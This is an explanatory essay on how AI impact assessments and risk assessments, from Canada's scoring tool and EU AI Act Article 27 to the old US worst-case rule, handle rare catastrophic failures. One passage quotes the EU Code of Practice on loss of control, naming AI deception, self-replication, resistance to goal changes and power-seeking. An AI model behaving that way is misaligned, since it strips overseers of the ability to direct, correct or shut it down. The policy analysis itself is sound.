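# How impact assessments and risk assessments treat rare catastrophic AI failures

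## What an impact assessment and a risk assessment record

An impact assessment is a structured record, written before or during an activity, of the effects the activity could have on people, society or the environment. A risk assessment covers many of the same effects, but its author also judges how likely each harm is and combines that with how severe it would be. Firms and public bodies were writing both in fields such as finance and environmental planning long before modern AI, and lawmakers have since applied them to AI systems. Canada has required an impact assessment for its government's new automated decision systems since April 2020, and the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains several duties to assess risks or impacts.

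Most of these documents deal with harms that occur often enough to be counted, such as a wrongly refused loan. Some researchers and governments also worry about a much rarer kind of failure, in which humans lose control of a very capable AI model and people die on a large scale. Such a failure may be extremely unlikely, or nobody may know how likely it is. The choice of format affects whether and how an assessment covers it.

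### The contents of each document

The AI Act's "fundamental rights impact assessment" is a convenient specimen of the first format, because the law itself lists the contents. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 27*, certain organisations that use a high-risk AI system, chiefly public bodies and private firms that provide public services, must complete one before first use. They have to describe:

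- the processes in which the system will work;
- how long and how often they will use it;
- the categories of people and groups whom it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those people;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- the measures they will take if the harms occur, including complaint mechanisms.

According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, users' duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act apply from 2 December 2027.

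Two of the six items use the word "likely" (the people likely to be affected, and the harms likely to affect them), so a user of the system has to consider likelihood when deciding what to list. None of the items is itself a probability, and the user never has to write a figure or a rating next to an entry.

Organisations that follow ISO/IEC 42005, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), produce a longer document of the same kind. It covers the system's intended and unintended uses, its data and models, the parties it directly affects, its benefits and harms, its possible failures and its foreseeable misuse. ISO describes the purpose as understanding how an AI system may affect individuals, groups or society at large. The standard's introduction adds that an organisation can use what it learns in its overall risk assessment. On this account, the impact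 assessment comes first, and its list of effects becomes an input to the risk assessment.

A risk assessment needs at least a probability and a severity for each harm. *Article 3*(2) of the EU's AI Act defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of ..." and the severity of that harm. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the American standards agency NIST, defines it in nearly the same way, as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Each entry can be a number or a word on a scale, such as "rare" for probability and "severe" for severity.

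*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that "probability", "severity" and "combination" in the Act's definition of risk each allow several readings. It also finds no specific method of calculation in the Commission's documents, from its original study of the bill to its recent guidelines. The most familiar way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each outcome and add up the results, which gives the expected harm, but the Act does not prescribe this method.

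### Two names that people swap

An assessment's title is a poor guide to which format it uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of assessment methods by a British research body, defines risk assessments as very similar to impact assessments except that they "look specifically at the likelihood of harmful outcomes". It also notes that people sometimes use "impact", "risk" and "harm" interchangeably when naming these methods. For example, it describes Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment as a mandatory "risk assessment tool". This tool is an online questionnaire with 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation, which together determine a system's "impact level".

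The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA. Although the "IA" in the name stands for "impact assessment", the OECD, which catalogues national and international AI policies, describes HUDERIA as a way to identify and analyse risks, "including their severity and probability". HUDERIA thus combines the two kinds of assessment, requiring both a description of harms and some statement of how probable they are.

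Some impact assessments do consider probability. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that impact and risk assessments usually share the same steps: identify the risks, prioritize them, plan mitigations, monitor, and communicate the results. Assessors tend to weigh likelihood when prioritizing risks, along with the size and scope of a harm and who would suffer it. How much likelihood counts varies by instrument and can be determined only from the instrument's text.

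"Impact assessment" also has two older meanings outside AI. One is the environmental impact statement, which describes what a dam, a road or a power station would do to its surroundings. American federal law has required these statements for major projects since the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. They are an ancestor of the AI version and are useful to study because environmental lawyers had to decide decades ago what an agency should write about an unlikely disaster.

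"Impact assessment" can also mean a government's study of the costs and benefits of a law it intends to propose. The European Commission's *Revised operational guidance on taking account of fundamental rights* (2025) is for officials who write these studies. They are to check early whether a planned measure would limit anyone's rights, gather evidence on whether it is necessary and proportionate, and look for less intrusive alternatives. The AI Act had such a study too, and Gasiola and colleagues report that the Commission said in it that it could not quantify the effect on fundamental rights, at least not in money. "The AI Act's impact assessment" can therefore mean either a 2021 study of the bill or the form that a public body completes under Article 27. The contrast between impact and risk assessments applies only to impact assessments of AI systems and environmental impact assessments.

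### Severity and probability

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. The usual breakdown comes from the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. Under their official commentary, companies judge severity by "scale, scope and irremediable character" (quoted from *Pillar 2*, an online copy from Shift, a non-profit that specialises in the principles). These terms mean how grave the harm is for each person, how many people suffer it, and whether anyone can put it right afterwards. A harm can rate high on one measure and low on another. Losing a week's income is a modest harm to most people, even if it happens to a hundred thousand of them, and a repayment largely undoes it. A single wrongful death is grave and permanent but has a scope of one.

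Severity is hard to measure when the harms are of different kinds. Gasiola and colleagues note that money is a suitable unit for damage to property but not for harm to freedom of expression or the rule of law. They suggest that assessors can often rank harms by seriousness even when they cannot quantify them. Deaths are easier to count than infringements of rights, so for the worst AI failures, severity is easier to estimate than likelihood.

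Probability is the chance that a stated event happens within a stated period, so a figure is ambiguous unless both are specified. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. It might mean that rain fell on 40% of similar days in the past, or that rain will fall for 40% of today, in which case it is nearly certain to rain at some point. Similarly, the chance that one interaction with an AI system causes harm may be tiny while the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is large. Gasiola and colleagues worry that companies left to choose their own definition will pick the one that makes their risk look smallest, which they call "risk hacking".

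### Catastrophic harm and loss of control

Catastrophic harm means harm on the scale of mass death or comparable damage. There is no single threshold, and each law or study sets its own. The European Commission's list of 68 definitions for the AI Act does not include catastrophe. The Act's threshold for a "serious incident" is far lower than catastrophic harm, and serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment is enough to meet it. The Act uses "systemic risk" for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The term covers significant effects on public health, safety or society as a whole that can spread widely, but its definition does not specify a number of victims.

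Rating scales can have a similar gap. If the top level of an impact scale starts at a serious local disaster, a million deaths would get the same rating as a harm thousands of times smaller. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) offers an impact scale that closely follows one in NIST's guide to assessing information-security risks, but adds factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society.

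The clearest official definition of loss of control is in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers of the most advanced models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 1.4 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, describes the danger as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources, including deception, self-replication, a model's resistance to having its goals changed, power-seeking, and a mismatch between what the model pursues and what people intended. The Code treats loss of control as one of four specified systemic risks, along with help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, large-scale cyber-attacks, and harmful manipulation.

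This definition of loss of control doesn't specify a level of harm. In principle, humans could lose the ability to shut down a model that then does very little. To estimate the probability of catastrophic harm from loss of control, an assessor has to multiply the probability of losing control by the probability that the model would then cause a catastrophe. Two people who give different odds for "loss of control" may differ only in how much of this sequence they include. The Code does include some material on severity. Its list of characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk includes harm that outpaces attempts to contain it and harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse. Developers who sign the Code also agree to consider both probability and severity when it is unclear how to interpret the list of risks.

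### An invented example: the benefits agency

The following example and its numbers are invented. A benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year. It deploys an AI agent to process them, which is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agent runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. A separate company develops the model and also supplies it to many other customers.

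Harm A is wrongful refusal. The agent turns down 1% of claims that it should have approved or referred, so about 1,000 people a year go without money they are owed. Some will face severe hardship for a few months. But all of them can appeal, and the agency can pay the arrears.

In Harm B, humans lose control of the underlying model and one million people die. Nobody knows the annual probability. One expert might estimate 1 in 1,000, another 1 in 100,000, and a third 1 in 10 million, which makes the highest estimate ten thousand times the lowest.

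| | What an impact assessment would record | What a risk assessment would record |
|---|---|---|
| Harm A | Claimants lose income they are entitled to; those without savings suffer most; appeals and back payments can repair it | Severity: moderate, about 1,000 people a year, mostly reversible. Probability: 1% per claim |
| Harm B | Humans can no longer direct or shut down the model; a million people die, inside and outside the agency's country; nothing can repair it | Severity: one million deaths, irreversible. Probability: 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million per year |

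Both formats can record Harm A without much difficulty. The agency can audit a sample of refusals and correct its 1% estimate if the rate turns out to be 2%. It only has to be clear about which event it is measuring, because a 1% chance per claim makes at least one wrongful refusal during the year practically certain.

The right-hand column is meant to hold one number, but B has three. If the assessor picks the first, B may look like the most important entry in the file; if the assessor picks the third, B may look negligible. Stating the probability per claim instead of per year can also make it look smaller. An annual chance of 1 in 100,000, spread over the agency's 100,000 claims, becomes 1 in 10 billion per claim, which is arithmetically correct but badly misleading. If the assessor refuses to guess and leaves the cell empty, B is hard to rank against other harms.

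The impact assessment avoids that difficulty because it has no such cell. It may describe B accurately in one line, but a reader can't tell from it how much to spend on preventing B. B may well be left out altogether. An agency official working through Article 27 has to list harms likely to affect particular groups when the system is used for benefits claims, and could reasonably conclude that the loss of a frontier model is neither likely nor related to benefits.

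B is arguably not the agency's responsibility, because the danger comes from a model that many other organisations use, the agency cannot inspect how the developer trained it, and refusing to deploy the agent might hardly change the odds. The EU's Code accordingly makes developers responsible for assessing loss of control. Developers have better information, but their staff also have to decide whether to write down a description, a number or both, and they have no record of past catastrophes to count either. What happens to B, then, and does anything the assessor writes about it change what people do with the model?

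## Assessments that list harms without likelihood

Canadian departments answer questions for points in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, while organisations covered by Article 27 of the EU's AI Act mostly write descriptions in their fundamental rights impact assessments. Neither has to assign a probability to each harm. Officials can leave the benefits agency's Harm B, a million deaths after humans lose control of the underlying model, out of both documents without ever judging it too unlikely to matter.

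### Canada's scoring system

Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, at the start of a project's design phase and again before the system goes into production. They must then publish the final results. The current version, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, more in total than when the Ada Lovelace Institute described it in 2023. Points for the risk answers add up to a "raw impact score" of at most 169.

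| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of 169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The percentage score determines the impact level. A score of up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and above 75% is Level IV (very high). A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for mitigation can deduct 15% from its raw score before the level is determined.

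The level determines which safeguards are required. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a Level I project needs no peer review, Levels II and III need at least one expert reviewer, and Level IV needs at least two. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one employment insurance system list a score of 30 points, which placed it at Level I, so the department did not have to arrange a peer review or provide a notice.

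A system with the maximum score in the impact area and no points elsewhere would have 52 points out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". Level III starts at about 86 points, so even the worst possible answers about impact would leave the project about 34 points short. A system with no impact points and the maximum score in the other five areas would have 117 points, or 69%, and would count as "high impact".

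Neither case is realistic, because a system with grave effects would also score points elsewhere, for instance for its data or the kind of decision it makes. But the arithmetic shows that additive scoring limits how much an extreme harm can count. Each answer has a maximum score, and once an outcome is bad enough to reach it, a worse one adds no points.

In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero (2024) examined an older version of the Canadian tool, which had a maximum score of 126 points. Five of its questions covered effects on rights and freedoms; equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; health and well-being; economic interests; and ecosystems. Departments answered each on a four-step scale from "little to no" to "very high" impact. By his count, effects on fundamental rights could add at most 20 points, or 16% of the total.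 That is an average of four points a question, about 3% of the maximum. If an agency changed its answer on health from the lowest step to the highest because a million people might die, its score would hardly change, and it could have given the same top answer for a thousand deaths.

Mantelero also objects that the scoring gives no evidence for its 80% and 15% thresholds, and that data management carried more points than impact (44 against 42). It still does in the 2026 version. His main objection is that the single total combines effects on different rights, which hides how badly any one right is affected.

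The tool takes some account of probability. The project questions cover "risk of system exploitation", and an official who answers a question about potential impacts will have some idea of how likely they are. But the published method has no step at which the department states the probability of a harm and combines it with the severity, so a reader of the final score can't tell how much likelihood influenced the answers.

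### Unknown answers

Harm B fits best under the Canadian questionnaire's question about health and well-being. An official at the benefits agency who thinks of B at all has to choose a level of impact, even though the level may not be known. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's instruction is: "If the answer to a question is unknown, select the lowest score option". An earlier edition of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had the same instruction, so it isn't a slip in the latest revision.

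For B, this is about the worst rule, because it gives an unknown answer the same score as a safe one. The rule also applies to questions about the algorithm, such as whether the system will keep learning as people use it. An agency that rents a frontier model from another company may be unable to answer some of these questions, and it scores lower the less it knows about the model.

The rule has some merit in ordinary cases. Teams complete the first version of the assessment while much of the design is still undecided, and if every gap scored the maximum, harmless projects would start at Level IV. Teams can fill the gaps in the second round, before production, and departments must review the assessment on a schedule after that. But the probability and scale of B will be as unclear at launch as they were at the start of the project.

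Peer review could catch the problem, because reviewers check the department's answers against the available evidence. However, peer review begins at Level II, which takes about 44 points. A project that stays below that score because its staff didn't know the answers gets no peer review.

The deduction for mitigation has a similar weakness. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, so an agency could do well on them and take 15% off its score without addressing the risk of losing control of the model. For example, a project with 95 raw points would fall from 56% to 48%, and so from Level III to Level II.

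The tool is still a reasonable way to sort administrative systems. It handles wrongful refusal, the agency's Harm A, quite well, because it includes questions about economic interests, how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an early paper on the tool, gives transparency as the aim of the scoring, so that a department can see exactly where it picks up risk and where it could reduce it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells reviewers that, in addition to the questionnaire, departments need continuous risk management based on a recognised framework. If Harm B has a place in Canadian practice, it is probably in that continuous risk management.

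### Who completes an Article 27 assessment, and from when

The EU AI Act's version, in Article 27, assigns no points, and nearly all of its six required items are descriptions. The duty to complete it falls on "deployers", the Act's word for organisations that use an AI system, not on "providers", which develop it or put it on the market. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

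High-risk systems in critical infrastructure are exempt from this assessment, even when a public body uses them, although many people would look there first for a rare disaster. Mantelero reports that the European Parliament, which introduced the assessment during the negotiations, wanted it for all high-risk systems outside critical infrastructure. The other two institutions narrowed it to the present list.

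Accounts of the starting date conflict because the EU changed its timetable in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the change, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates its publication in the EU's Official Journal to 24 July. The law sets 2 December 2027 as the date for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which are the uses Article 27 covers. Systems in use before then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that starts using its AI agent in early 2027 might therefore not have to carry out an assessment until 2030.

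The Commission's AI Office also has to produce a template questionnaire, and deployers will send the completed form to a national supervisory authority. Under the Omnibus, they can refer to or copy in parts of the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law may already require of them. The Commission is consulting on a draft, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights has called for clear and consistent guidance on these assessments. Most deployers will presumably fill in whatever boxes the final template has, so whether it has one for likelihood may matter more in practice than the wording of the Article.

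### Is "likely" a filter?

Deployers have to identify the groups "likely to be affected" and then the specific risks of harm "likely to have an impact" on those groups. Read strictly, this wording limits the list to harms that will probably, or at least quite plausibly, reach one of the groups. Harm B would not qualify even at the highest of the three expert estimates, 1 in 1,000 a year. The official can leave it out without explaining why, because the Article doesn't require a list of rejected harms.

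Mantelero reads the word as a criterion of likelihood, but he concludes from it that the assessment is a forecast, in which the deployer identifies risks, estimates them and then reduces them. He rejects merely describing the rights at stake in general terms and proposing some measures. He thinks EU digital law does not distinguish impact assessments from risk assessments, and he uses the two terms interchangeably. On this reading, B could appear on the list with a low likelihood and a very high severity.

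The Act's text partly supports Mantelero. Its definition of "risk" includes probability, so a deployer who lists "risks of harm" can't entirely ignore probability. But none of the six items requires a rating, and a deployer who provides none can point to the literal wording. Mantelero concedes that the final Article is less detailed than Parliament's draft, but argues that the full method is still necessary and that leaving out the details only made compliance harder.

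Even if the agency judges B "likely" enough to include, Article 27 does not require deployers to rank the harms they list. The form might list a million deaths between a confusing letter and a late payment, with a paragraph and a proposed measure for each. A supervisor reading it could tell that the agency had thought of B, but not whether it considered B more pressing than the letter.

Some voluntary tools for deployers do add ratings. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for EU-funded researchers and states that it is not official EU guidance. Users rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). The Catalan data protection authority has released similar free software that rates four risk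 indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

These ratings do not guarantee that B gets much weight. In the method Mantelero proposed in 2024, likelihood combines the probability of the harm with "exposure", meaning how much of the group at risk it could affect. He measures exposure as a share of the group because fixed headcounts can mislead. If a health system discriminates against all 5,000 people in a country who have a rare disease, the number looks small even though it includes everyone at risk. Using shares has a perverse effect for B, because the group at risk is everyone alive. A million deaths among eight billion people is about 0.01%, the same share as a dozen or so in every 100,000 benefit claimants. B would therefore rate low on both probability and exposure.

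Severity, by contrast, pushes B's rating up. It combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to reverse it, and B is at the top of both scales. The final rating depends on how the experts who design the matrix rate the combination of low likelihood and very high severity. Mantelero leaves the design to them, case by case, and asks them to record their choices.

The last of the six items requires deployers to describe what they will do if the risks materialise, "including the arrangements for internal governance and complaint mechanisms". This is sensible for a wrongly refused claim, but a complaints procedure cannot help a million people who have died. Mantelero tries to give the item more force by distinguishing the materialisation of a risk from the materialisation of harm. He writes that the risk from the atomic bomb materialised during the experiments to build it, and the harm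 came when somebody used it. By analogy, the agency's duty to act would begin when it designs its use of the model. This reading would suit B much better, but it strains the meaning of "materialisation", and the reference to complaints suggests that the drafters were thinking at least partly of what happens after harm has occurred.

### Intended use, and who does the assessing

An Article 27 assessment starts from the system's intended purpose. The deployer describes the processes in which it will use the system "in line with" that purpose, and the affected groups, harms and oversight measures all follow from that description. An official who starts by describing how a system processes benefit claims will find harms from mishandled claims, such as lost money or unfair treatment, but has no reason to consider loss of control over the underlying model.

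The limit is not absolute, because deployers must take account of the provider's information about the system. That information must cover known or foreseeable circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42005 is broader and also covers unintended uses and possible failures. An agency that followed it would at least have a heading for B, and a later risk assessment could then consider B's probability.

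Canada's tool is narrower in one respect. Mantelero points out that it covers how automating a decision generally affects people's rights. For example, a system that decides who gets free health care affects the right to health even when it works perfectly. He argues that an assessment under Article 27 should instead concentrate on harmful decisions caused by problems in the algorithm's design, context or functioning. Such an assessment would cover malfunctions, which is a step towards B, but only malfunctions in decisions about particular people.

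Mantelero says that a deployer can't properly carry out the assessment without information from the provider, and he criticises the Act for its vague rules on passing it along. He thinks a clear duty of disclosure would have worked better. The provider's own risk management also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the design of the system or through technical information. A firm that builds a claims-handling agent on somebody else's model could plausibly say that loss of control over that model is not a risk it can reduce in these ways.

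Better information would not solve everything, because each deployer assesses only its own use. If 10,000 organisations build services on the same model, each can truthfully write that its own contribution to the chance of catastrophe is negligible, and none of their assessments will cover the combined risk. Only the model's developer sees its total use. The AI Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a separate duty to assess systemic risks, so the omission from Article 27 is partly a division of labour. It becomes a gap only if the developer's assessment is poor, or if somebody treats the deployer's assessment as a complete account of the dangers.

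### The case for leaving probability out

Some assessors leave out likelihood deliberately. According to Mantelero, the Dutch interior ministry's assessment of algorithms and fundamental rights is based on how seriously a system infringes a right and whether a competing interest justifies the infringement. It grades infringements without using probability. A serious infringement needs a justification, a medium one needs due diligence, and a minor one has no special conditions.

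Leaving out likelihood is reasonable for many uses of AI. If a city tracks every driver in real time, the intrusion on privacy is certain, and the open questions are how serious it is and whether anything justifies it. Mantelero quotes another scholar, Katerina Demetzou, who distinguishes an interference, which has already happened, from a risk, which is hypothetical. Likelihood matters only for risks, where it is essential. Mantelero concludes that the Dutch model is incomplete because it treats risks as if they were interferences.

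Harm B is hypothetical in this sense, and the Dutch grading works badly for it. If officials applied the grading literally, a possible million deaths would count as the most serious infringement, so any public body that used a frontier model would need the strongest justification, even for drafting letters. In practice, officials would probably dismiss B as far-fetched before grading it, thereby judging its probability without writing that judgement down.

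A deeper argument is that if a right is more than one interest among others, neither a low probability nor a large benefit should be enough to justify violating it. Mantelero makes part of this argument when he contrasts a rights-based assessment with a "pure risks/benefits approach" in which economic interests have the same standing as everything else. He also opposes any index that lets one right compensate for another, so good data protection would not excuse a credit-scoring system that discriminates. Competing interests can sometimes justify restricting a right, but only after the assessor has measured the effect on each right separately.

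This gives B some protection, because the agency could not set a million deaths against quicker decisions for claimants and report a favourable balance. But it is an argument against trading rights, and Mantelero still considers estimating likelihood indispensable. His account of mitigation makes likelihood even more important. He counts a measure as mitigation only if it lowers the chance of the harm, because merely softening the consequences means accepting some violation of the right. On that test, nobody could tell whether a safeguard against B had achieved anything without at least a rough idea of how it changed the odds.

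Plain description also lets more people contribute. Claimants know better than statisticians what three months without money does to a household. A page of probabilities may put them off, and it leaves the discussion to specialists. Mantelero values participation because it can reduce bias and exclusion and improve how assessors frame the risks. He regrets that the Act only says deployers "could involve" affected groups, whereas Parliament's draft would have given outside bodies six weeks to respond. But he thinks affected people can help assess likelihood as well as severity, so including probability doesn't have to shut them out.

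Claimants' participation could greatly change the assessment of Harm A, but it is less clear what they would add on Harm B. They are no more at risk from B than anyone else, and their experience of the benefits system does not help predict how a frontier model might behave. Mantelero asks how a deployer should identify affected groups and what entitles an organisation to represent them. For B, the affected group is all of humanity, which a six-week consultation by a benefits agency is poorly suited to reach. Members of the public can usefully say how much danger they would accept and for what benefit, but they need to be told something about the odds first.

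The strongest reason for leaving out a figure is that it may be made up. A decimal looks like a measurement even if an official guessed it. In its analysis of the Canadian tool, the World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that scores can create risks through errors and misinterpretation, especially when users have little documentation. Mantelero opposes using any numerical values in these assessments. He writes that a sensor can measure the temperature of a room, but nobody can measure in the same way how much a credit-scoring system discriminates. He prefers ordered labels such as "low", "medium", "high" and "very high".

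This worry is most justified for B, where expert estimates are so far apart that any single figure would imply far more knowledge than anyone has. A label tells the reader more than no label at all, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because "low" could mean 1 in 1,000 a year or 1 in 10 million, and the reader can't tell which the assessor meant.

An official who doesn't know how likely a harm is can give a range and say how uncertain it is, rather than invent a figure or leave the box empty. Mantelero considers it best practice for experts to show how confident they are in an assessment, including how reliable, relevant and recent their evidence is, whether they have the right expertise, and how far they agree with one another. An entry for B might then give its severity as very high and its annual probability as somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million, and add that the evidence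 is thin and the experts disagree. Neither Canada's scoring method nor the list in Article 27 requires such a statement of confidence.

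## Worst-case analysis as a legal duty and as a rule for deciding

Canada's questionnaire gives an unknown answer the lowest score, but American environmental law once treated missing information in nearly the opposite way. A federal rule issued in 1978 and replaced in 1986 required an agency to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was if the agency wanted to go ahead with a project despite lacking important information about its harms. This requirement made the environmental impact statement a hybrid format decades before anyone wrote one for AI.

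### The 1978 rule

The rule came from the Council on Environmental Quality, the small White House office that oversees how agencies carry out the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The Council reprinted the text in the Federal Register (1986) when it replaced the rule. An agency had to work through four steps:

1. If it found gaps in what it knew about a project's significant harms, it had to disclose them.
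2. If the missing information was essential to a choice among alternatives, and the cost of getting it was not "exorbitant", the agency had to get it.
3. If the cost was exorbitant, or if the information was important and nobody knew how to obtain it, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm.
4. If it then went ahead, it had to analyse the worst case and give some "indication" of how probable or improbable that case was.

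The legal scholar Valerie Fogleman recounts in *Worst Case Analyses* (1987) that the first draft caused little controversy, but some commenters feared it would put too much emphasis on improbable events. The Council added the probability clause to address their concern. The clause required an "indication" of probability, which did not have to be a number.

Under 1981 guidance, for example, an agency that did not know how many young fish a cooling plant would draw into its pipes had to consider that the whole fishery might be lost. It also had to describe milder and more likely outcomes. The Council later found nothing in its records to explain why it had chosen worst-case analysis. Its best guess, in the Federal Register (1985), was that the drafters wanted to stop agencies from giving uncertainty no weight.

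In *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (1983), Nicholas Yost, who had led the drafting of the worst-case requirement, argued that its purpose was to address improbable disasters. Nobody would need a special analysis to reject a nuclear plant with a 60% chance of melting down within ten years. But people also refuse to put a nuclear plant in the middle of San Francisco, even though a meltdown is improbable, because of what could happen. Yost wanted agencies to study that kind of danger professionally. He also recalled that American nuclear regulators had long dismissed the most severe class of reactor accident as too improbable, and required its consideration only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

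### How the courts enforced it

Agencies mostly ignored the rule until 1983, when the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (opinion on Justia). The Army Corps of Engineers was considering permits for an oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas. Its impact statement discussed oil spills but not the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo. The best available model tracked a spill for only 24 hours.

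The trial judge excused the Corps from analyzing such a spill on the grounds that it was remote and any analysis would be guesswork. The appeals court rejected both reasons. It held that the spill's remoteness belonged in the statement of probability, where the person making the decision could consider it, and was not among the conditions that triggered the rule. It also held that an analysis that goes beyond the limits of existing knowledge can't meet the usual standard of accuracy and needs only "a base of information upon which to project past these limits". Data on the bay's tides and currents would be enough.

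The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, went further in two cases about herbicides. In the first, *Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays v. Clark* (1983), Judge Eugene Wright reviewed the Bureau of Land Management's plan to spray forests in Oregon. The trial court had found considerable scientific uncertainty about what level of exposure was safe. The Bureau argued that it did not have to do a worst-case analysis because harm to people was improbable. According to Fogleman, the appeals court answered that the probability of harm was itself unknown.

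The Bureau then wrote a worst-case analysis that assumed a safe dose existed. In the second case, summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984), the Ninth Circuit upheld injunctions against the spraying. The court wanted the Bureau to analyse the possibility that the herbicides cause cancer at any dose, and then consider separately how likely this was.

Commentators disagree about how speculative that possibility was. In *Worst Case Analysis* (1989), Vicki O'Meara Masterman, a former government lawyer who opposed the rule, reads the decision as requiring a worst case whether or not any credible data supported it. The Bureau had told the court that there were no such data. But according to Fogleman, the trial court had found that part of the credible scientific community believed the herbicides might initiate cancer at any dose, and the Bureau did not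 challenge that finding. If Fogleman is right, the case that critics most often cited as forced conjecture was a scientific dispute in which the agency had presented only its own side.

### The conjecture objection and the 1986 rule

The Council first tried to narrow the rule through guidance. Its 1983 draft would have required a worst-case analysis only for effects above "an initial threshold of probability". Commenters objected that this would exclude the events the rule was meant to cover, and the Council withdrew the draft six months later. It then asked the public five questions, received 161 responses, and proposed a new rule in August 1985.

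The Council's main complaint was that the task had no limit. In the words of the Federal Register notice, "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'" by adding another variable to the scenario. The notice also quoted Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk. Slovic thought the rule had no discernible link to the disciplines that deal with uncertainty, and that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". The Council added that agencies were spending time and money on analyses that decision-makers did not find useful.

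Some of this was overstated. Yost counted fewer than five published decisions about worst-case analysis in the rule's first four years, when agencies were preparing impact statements for nearly 500 projects a year. The 1981 guidance had asked only for "reasonable projections". Fogleman also points out that the agencies turned to the Council after losing in court, and that the Justice Department, which had defended the herbicide spraying, sent the Council its own draft amendment.

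But the Council was right about the word "worst". The Galveston scenario was limited by the amount of oil a supertanker can carry. Harm B is the invented case in which humans lose control of a frontier model and a million people die. Nothing in that description explains why the toll would be a million rather than a billion, so an assessor told to find the worst case would have to assume that everyone dies.

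The final rule took effect in May 1986. When an agency could not obtain information about a "reasonably foreseeable" significant harm, it now had to state that the information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the harm using generally accepted scientific methods. The Council kept low-probability catastrophes in scope, provided that the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not based on "pure conjecture", and stayed within the "rule of reason", a doctrine under which courts excuse agencies from discussing remote and highly speculative consequences.

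The Council explained the conditions in its replies to comments in the Federal Register. "Credible" had its dictionary meaning, "capable of being believed". The Council declined to make risk assessment compulsory and let agencies choose their own method. Agencies could not present only the theory that suited them, because the summary had to include "responsible opposing views" with scientific support. Missing information triggered the duty, and credibility was a standard for the evidence the agency then used.

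| | 1978 rule | 1986 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Essential or important information is missing | Information about a reasonably foreseeable significant harm is missing |
| Required content | The worst case, along with likelier and milder outcomes | A summary of credible evidence and an evaluation of the harm |
| Probability | Some indication required | Optional |
| Remote catastrophes | Included, given a base of information | Included if they meet the three conditions |

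The third row is odd because the earlier rule, which critics attacked for ignoring likelihood, required some statement of it, while the more scientific 1986 rule did not. A commenter had asked the Council to require a statement of probability in the new rule. The Council refused, although it encouraged agencies to provide one when the data were "relatively reliable". No estimate is reliable for Harm B, so an agency could have followed the 1986 rule without saying anything about how likely that harm was.

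A second weakness, according to Fogleman, is that the agency decides what counts as credible. If it finds the evidence for a catastrophe unconvincing, it can disclose that information is missing, explain why that information is relevant, and stop there. The duty to include opposing views limits this discretion only when those views meet the same standard.

### Later cases

The Ninth Circuit kept ordering worst-case analyses after 1986, reasoning that the old rule had only codified what NEPA already required. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a ski resort in Washington State. According to Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion, the state's game department feared the local mule deer herd could shrink by more than half, while the Forest Service put the possible loss at 15%. The Ninth Circuit had held that if the Service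 could not get enough information for a reasoned assessment, it had to analyse the worst case.

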